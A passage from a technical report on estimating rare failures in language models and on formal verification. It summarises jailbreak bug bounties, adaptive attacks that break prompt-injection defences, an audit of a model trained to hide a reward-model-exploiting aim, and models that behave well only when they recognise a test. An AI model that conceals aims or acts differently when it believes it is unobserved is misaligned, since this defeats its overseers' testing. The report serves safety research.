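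The first approach, importance sampling, used gradients to draw prompts that make the target token more likely. It works only if the search finds some prompts that produce the target.

The second, *activation extrapolation*, needs no such example. It records the network's internal values just before the output on ordinary prompts, and estimates how often they would reach the region where the network outputs the target token. The better of two versions splits each recorded list of values into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can therefore pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations.

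Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme once in 10,000 runs. The budget then provides about 6.6 extreme examples of each part, which combine into about 43 artificial runs with the target. Dividing 43 by 4.3 billion gives the correct probability, 10⁻⁸, even if the target never appeared in a real run. But if the two parts tend to be extreme together, the true probability is higher than the estimate.

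Overall, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. The comparison makes all the methods look somewhat more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A tester looking for unknown failures would not have those probabilities.

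Extrapolation may still be useful where search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full replies from much larger models, keeping the prompt fixed and varying the reply. To make harmful replies more common, they added a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values, a technique called *activation steering*. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the steered model once in five. About 100 of 500 replies from the steered model will be harmful, and the estimate counts each of these as 1/2,000 of a reply on average. Sampling 500 replies from the original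 model would probably find no harmful ones.

The weight of a reply is a product with one factor per token, so long replies can make the estimate unstable, just as long simulations do. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by using the steered model only for the beginning of a reply and generating the rest with the original model, so that every later factor equals one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

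The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. It also covers only one prompt at a time, and the rewording experiment shows that the result for one prompt is a poor guide to the result for another. But with estimates for 30% of the rewordings, Angell and colleagues could predict the highest probability among the other 70% fairly reliably.

### Two long searches with different endings

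Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, organised two large searches for failures in a defence called constitutional classifiers. These are additional models that check users' prompts and Claude's replies and block harmful content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues concentrate on *universal* jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They report on the first search, a bug bounty with rewards of up to $15,000. The company's web page, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds the results of a public demo in February 2025:

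| | Bug bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| People who got answers to all of them | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline case |

The bug bounty and the demo ran under different conditions, so the demo does not prove that the bug bounty missed a failure. The bug bounty used a prototype that refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic revised the classifiers afterwards. The demo also gave participants instant feedback from an automatic grader, which Anthropic says made the search easier.

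Even if the two systems had been identical, the results would not conflict. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, and every hour has the same chance of success, a 4,720-hour search finds none 28% of the time. In the demo, nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, so a company that had stopped then would have reported no failures.

The outcome also depends heavily on the specification. The demo produced one counterexample to the rule against universal jailbreaks, but it produced hundreds to a rule against detailed answers to any of the eight questions, since 339 people got past the first question. Participants in the bug bounty also obtained some harmful information, and the most successful one got answers to six of the ten questions in about as much detail as a model without safeguards would give.

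Whether a result counts as a failure can depend on what the system under test includes. One report in the bug bounty looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply. They did not count it as a failure of the classifiers, but it was a failure of the complete system that users would have used.

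### Retesting published defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others *prompt injections*, which are instructions that a third party hides in a document or tool result to redirect a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero. Those evaluations had typically used a fixed list of old attacks or a general search method not tailored to the defence.

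Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and set no tight limit on computing time. They used several kinds of automated search and an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and no defence was robust. Against two defences that modify the prompt, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. The human participants succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

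In the Bayesian formula for unsuccessful searches, d was close to zero for the original tests, so their clean results were almost no evidence that the defences worked. The new attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. The rates also can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail, because the researchers selected these 12 themselves.

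### Planted faults and hidden aims

Planting faults gives a more direct estimate of d. Lin and colleagues changed the rules in the agents' instructions to create eight faulty airline agents and eight faulty retail agents. They then ran three sets of tests on them, one from AdaT², one from AgentEval and one from a simpler baseline that generates tests directly:

| Tests | Airline faults found | Retail faults found |
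|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| AgentEval | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Direct baseline | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

AdaT² had more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, which probably explains part of its lead. Its estimated d is 1 for one agent and 0.5 for the other, so a value measured on one agent may not apply to another. The estimates are also imprecise because each is based on only eight faults. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.63 to 1 and 0.16 to 0.84, respectively. All three sets of tests missed the same four retail faults, so combining the sets would still have missed those faults.

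A changed rule in an agent's instructions is a fairly simple fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues instead trained a fault into a model. They taught it to exploit flaws in the *reward models* that rate a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered it. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. One model and four teams are too few to estimate d, but the result suggests that a search limited to conversation can miss aims that a search with more access finds.

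### Models that recognise a test

All the methods above assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption can fail for a language model because its input often contains clues about whether it is being tested, such as an obviously invented company. Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme case called *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only when its input suggests that it is in training.

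A statistical conclusion can be much weaker if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 10,000 random tests but recognises 99% of them as tests and behaves well on those for that reason. Only the other 100 are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.03%. The tester usually cannot tell which 100 tests those were.

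A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Suppose testers ask a model to attack simulated computers, but a misconfiguration has connected the model to the internet. It may then break into real systems while treating them as part of the exercise.

Such a break-in would not show how the model behaves when testers describe the systems as real. To find out, testers would have to run the same tasks with the systems described as simulated and as real. They should therefore treat the claim that a situation is simulated as part of the input and vary it like any other disturbance.

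Wu and Hilton propose another approach for models that behave well only in training. Testers would draw prompts from a distribution broad enough to give every possible real situation at least a tiny probability, and estimate how likely the model is to do something catastrophic. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident, or the estimate would raise false alarms. If the dangerous prompts are too rare or too well hidden for any search to find, the estimate would have to come from a method such as activation extrapolation. Wu and Hilton tested such methods only on models with up to four layers, and only for single-token failures.

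## Proofs about language models

A proof about every prompt in a set would cover prompts that no search can find, and it would hold even for a model that can detect when it is being tested. Such proofs face two separate obstacles for frontier language models. Verifiers cannot yet compute useful bounds through a large transformer, the type of network almost all of these models use, and nobody can formally define which outputs are harmful or deceptive.

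Better engineering may remove the first obstacle. Standard bound propagation has to fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds into the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split them across several processors in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that solvers and bounding methods so far work only on small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

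The second obstacle is defining the property to be proved, and it would remain even with unlimited computing power. Developers could define a harmful text as one that a judge model rates above some threshold, but that definition would include the judge's mistakes, and so would any proof based on it. "Deceptive" is harder to define because it depends on more than the text. If a model writes that a file is empty when it is not, this may be a lie or an honest error. A specification would have to refer to the model's internal numerical values, and someone would have to know which of them amount to a belief.

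### Counting the prompts

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ prompts of n tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that a sound verifier that can only send prompts and read replies must in the worst case try essentially all Vⁿ prompts.

As with the spike at the start of the report, testing a model on some prompts cannot prove that it never gives a forbidden reply. A second model could match it on every prompt the verifier tried and give a forbidden reply to one the verifier skipped. If the model samples its tokens at random, even trying every prompt once is not enough, because the same prompt can produce a different reply the next time.

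A verifier with access to the weights and code can avoid this limit by reasoning about many prompts at once. For example, if the code that picks the next token always sets one token's probability to zero, anyone who reads that line can prove that the model never writes that token, whatever the prompt. For other properties, a short proof like this may not exist, even with access to the weights and code.

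Restricting the prompts also helps. If users can only fill in a ten-word template with five choices for each word, there are 5¹⁰ possible prompts (about 9.8 million), and a tester could run them all.

### Bounding one attention head

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between tokens. A head gives each token j a score sⱼ by multiplying a "query" from the current token with a "key" from token j. It then outputs a weighted average of values vⱼ, which it also computes from the tokens:

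y = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ).

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied how far this output can move in a chosen direction, so that y and each vⱼ are single numbers. If every token has a list of allowed substitutes, the exact answer is easy to compute. The output exceeds a limit r exactly when

Σ exp(sⱼ) (vⱼ − r) > 0.

Once the current token is fixed, each term depends on only one position, so the verifier can pick the worst substitute for each position separately. For the ten-word template, this takes a few hundred calculations for each value of r, including a separate pass for each choice of the current token. A deep model lacks this structure, because after the first layer each list of numbers depends on many tokens.

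The problem is much harder if each number in each embedding can vary over a range. Ataei proved that this case is NP-hard even with two tokens. The difficulty comes from multiplying a query and a key that both vary, rather than from the exponentials.

Ataei therefore also developed an approximate method and tested it on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But they were slow to compute. A bound for a single head took a median of 382 seconds with about a dozen tokens.

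Older methods give loose bounds partly because they bound one operation at a time. GPT-2 repeatedly rescales each token's 768 numbers according to their variance. If the total change to a token is limited, its numbers cannot all change by the maximum amount at once, but a method that bounds each number separately has to allow for that case. Ataei calculates that such a method overestimates, by a factor of 767, the part of the variance that grows with the square of the change.

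### GPT-2 near a single sentence

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined whole layers of GPT-2. Their input set contains every way of changing each number in the embeddings of an eight-token text by at most ε. The property is that the token with the most attention stays the same:

| Model and layer | ε | Certified | CROWN | Upper limit from attacks |
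|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% |

They also checked GPT-2 small's final output with ε = 0.002. The predicted next token still ranked above the other 19 most likely tokens for 45 of 50 inputs, and above every other token in the vocabulary for 20.

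These results are further from showing how the model behaves than they may seem. Zhang and colleagues measured that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the original text is the only input in the set that a user could type. Larger sets could include word substitutions, but not insertions or deletions, as *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) observes.

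Only the first-layer result is fully proved. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated the approximation error from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. On a small test model, the error limit they could prove was at least 75 times the sampled estimate, and a proof would have had to allow for that larger error. Their attacks found no counterexample to any certified result, but in this report's terms the results for deeper layers are still "unknown".

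Zhang and colleagues also built sets that contain real sentences, each spanned by five paraphrases. They tried these only on BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. One head's attention stayed on the same token in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set, and another's in 0% to 57%.

### A classifier in front of a chatbot

The safeNLP benchmark, which supplied the sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification competition, avoids both obstacles by verifying a small filter. Ladner and colleagues describe its two networks, each with 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into the embedding that the classifier uses as input.

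The benchmark's designers rewrote each sentence that the classifier should recognise, using typos, word changes and full paraphrases, and took the smallest box that contains all the resulting embeddings. A specification holds if the classifier recognises every point in the box. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these specifications and found counterexamples to the other 662.

A developer could use such a classifier to trigger the disclosure, so a proof about the classifier bears directly on what a chatbot does. But the proof starts from the embedding and doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which produces it. A new phrasing of the question may land outside the box, where the proof gives no guarantee, and an unrelated sentence may land inside it. *NLP Verification Towards a General Methodology for Certifying Robustness* calls this mismatch between regions and meanings the "embedding gap".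 The gap also affects the counterexamples, some of which may not be the embedding of any sentence.

The specification also does not rule out false positives. A network that classified every sentence as a question about robots would satisfy it, so developers still need ordinary accuracy tests.

### Checking interpretations

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal values mean, which might one day help define "deceptive". A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a short list of active features, each with a label such as "cultivating a pathogen". An auditor who relies on these labels needs to know that the second network represents the first accurately.

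Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, first attacked these lists by replacing one word with a synonym, which could change most of the 20 strongest features in GPT-2. In one example, a small rewording made a request about culturing a pathogen appear, from its strongest features, to be about workplace culture.

A verifier then bounded the difference between the autoencoder's reconstruction and GPT-2's actual values, for all values in a set around those produced by reworded sentences. In an early layer, the difference was below 1 for each number, about as much as rewording changes the values themselves. In later layers it was larger, and attacks confirmed that the increase was not just due to loose bounds. Training the autoencoder using the verifier's bounds cut the proven bound by about 90% in layer 6. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features provably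 stayed in the top 20.

Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of the rewordings that replaced one word with a synonym. A list of features that changes under rewording may therefore still describe the model accurately.

These proofs treat each layer separately. Ladner and Althoff drew each layer's input set around sampled values, so the set may leave out values that other rewordings produce. To connect the layers, they would have to prove that each layer's outputs stay inside the next layer's input set. In layer 6, the sets they could handle were about five times too small.

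### Replacing the model with an automaton

Another approach is to replace the transformer with something easier to analyse. A *weighted automaton* keeps a fixed-length list of numbers and multiplies it by a particular matrix for each token. It can represent probabilities over texts of any length, and ordinary algebra can then answer questions about all of them at once. For example, take an automaton that at each step writes "a" with probability 0.6, writes "b" with probability 0.1 and stops with probability 0.3. The probability that it never writes "b" is

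0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

Agarwal and colleagues show how to convert a one-layer transformer into such an automaton. They first rewrite attention as a network that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. (As printed, the construction divides by the total weight twice, but leaving out the last division fixes it.) They then tabulate the network's outputs on all combinations of short beginnings and endings, and derive a small automaton from the table.

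This table has the same counting problem, since with GPT-2's vocabulary and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The automaton is also only approximate, so Agarwal and colleagues add a statistical test of whether the model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as the automaton's. If the distance they use is at most 0.01, the two probabilities of any set of texts can differ by up to 0.005. Even if the automaton provably never writes a forbidden text, the model could therefore still write one in up to 1 of every 200 replies.

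Such methods work better in small, well-defined domains. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) analyses a four-layer version of GPT-2 that plans manufacturing steps using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The method follows the likely continuations and groups the unlikely ones together as unknown. For the model with the most training data, the probability of a successful plan was between 97.4% and 100%. This range covers the model's complete outputs, including their randomness, and can be calculated because the vocabulary is tiny and a correct plan has an exact definition.

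### Proofs of average performance

A proof can also concern how often a model is right, rather than whether it is ever wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved results of this kind for small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so they could check their results by running the models on every list.

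The models' attention goes mostly to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies whichever number receives the most attention. A proof can use this to cover many lists at once. For example, suppose a proof shows from the weights that the model is right whenever no number in the list is exactly one less than the largest. There are 63⁴ + 1 such lists, so the model's accuracy is at least 93.9%. This bound holds whether or not the model is right on the other 6.1% of lists, so nobody has to run the model on them.

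Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of how the model works, and a more accurate understanding gave better bounds. The main difficulty was the small errors that their explanations did not account for, which add up because a proof has to assume that they all push the model towards the wrong answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to other small networks in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. These networks combine two reorderings of five objects into one. The resulting proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

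Both tasks have a known right answer for every input, unlike most requests to a chatbot. An average also depends on the distribution of inputs, and a high average can hide rare but catastrophic failures. The evidence that understanding a network can shorten a proof about it may be the more useful result for safety.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

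- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which of these effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

The cruise-control proof described earlier has the same structure on a small scale, with equations of motion as the world model and a safe distance as the specification. The proposal would extend this structure to much more capable systems. A frontier model could produce a plan or a simpler controller for the verifier to check before anyone uses it, so the verifier need not analyse the model's weights.

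Critics mainly doubt the world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, and that the most serious threats involve systems nobody can model well enough. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a reliable model of its effects on the human body. Even with perfect equations, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Someone would also have to check that the machine in use is the one the proof describes.

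Supporters reply that the world model does not have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possible behaviours, as control engineers' models do when they include a bounded disturbance. AI systems can help build it. Developers can also limit a system to one task, compare observations with the world model's predictions, and switch to a simpler backup if the two diverge.

These replies are strongest for machines whose surroundings engineers can measure. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, apply reachability analysis to robots that take instructions from a language model. They acknowledge that precise models of real robots are hard to obtain and trust. A proof about a chatbot would need a world model that predicts what people do with the chatbot's answers. A model that covered everything people might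 do would probably include harm, and the proof would then fail for almost any chatbot.

### Proofs about software

Both obstacles are smaller for proofs about ordinary software. A program's steps have exact definitions, and so do many of the properties that engineers want, such as never reading outside a block of memory. The main barrier has been labour, and the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

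Language models now do much of this work. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. In some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

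Such a proof has a precise but narrow scope. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. They do not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs or other programs that use the library, and they do not rule out wrong answers that cause no crash. Where Claude fixed a bug, the proof applies to the corrected code, so users of the old version do not benefit until they update.

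A model can also prove properties of code it has written. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), language models write programs for graphics processors and then prove that the programs compute the same function as a reference program. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 30 problems, which the researchers had chosen from the kinds their tools support. The models also tried to prove that parallel threads never interfere with each other, but neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5 managed to prove this for all 30 problems. The reference program serves as the specification, but most software has no such reference.

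Engineers can use the same methods on the software around a language model. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a small program that rejects any amount above $100. A proof that the program enforces this limit holds for every prompt and every model, because it treats the model's output as a disturbance that can take any value. The agent could still make 50 payments of $99 unless the specification also limits the total.
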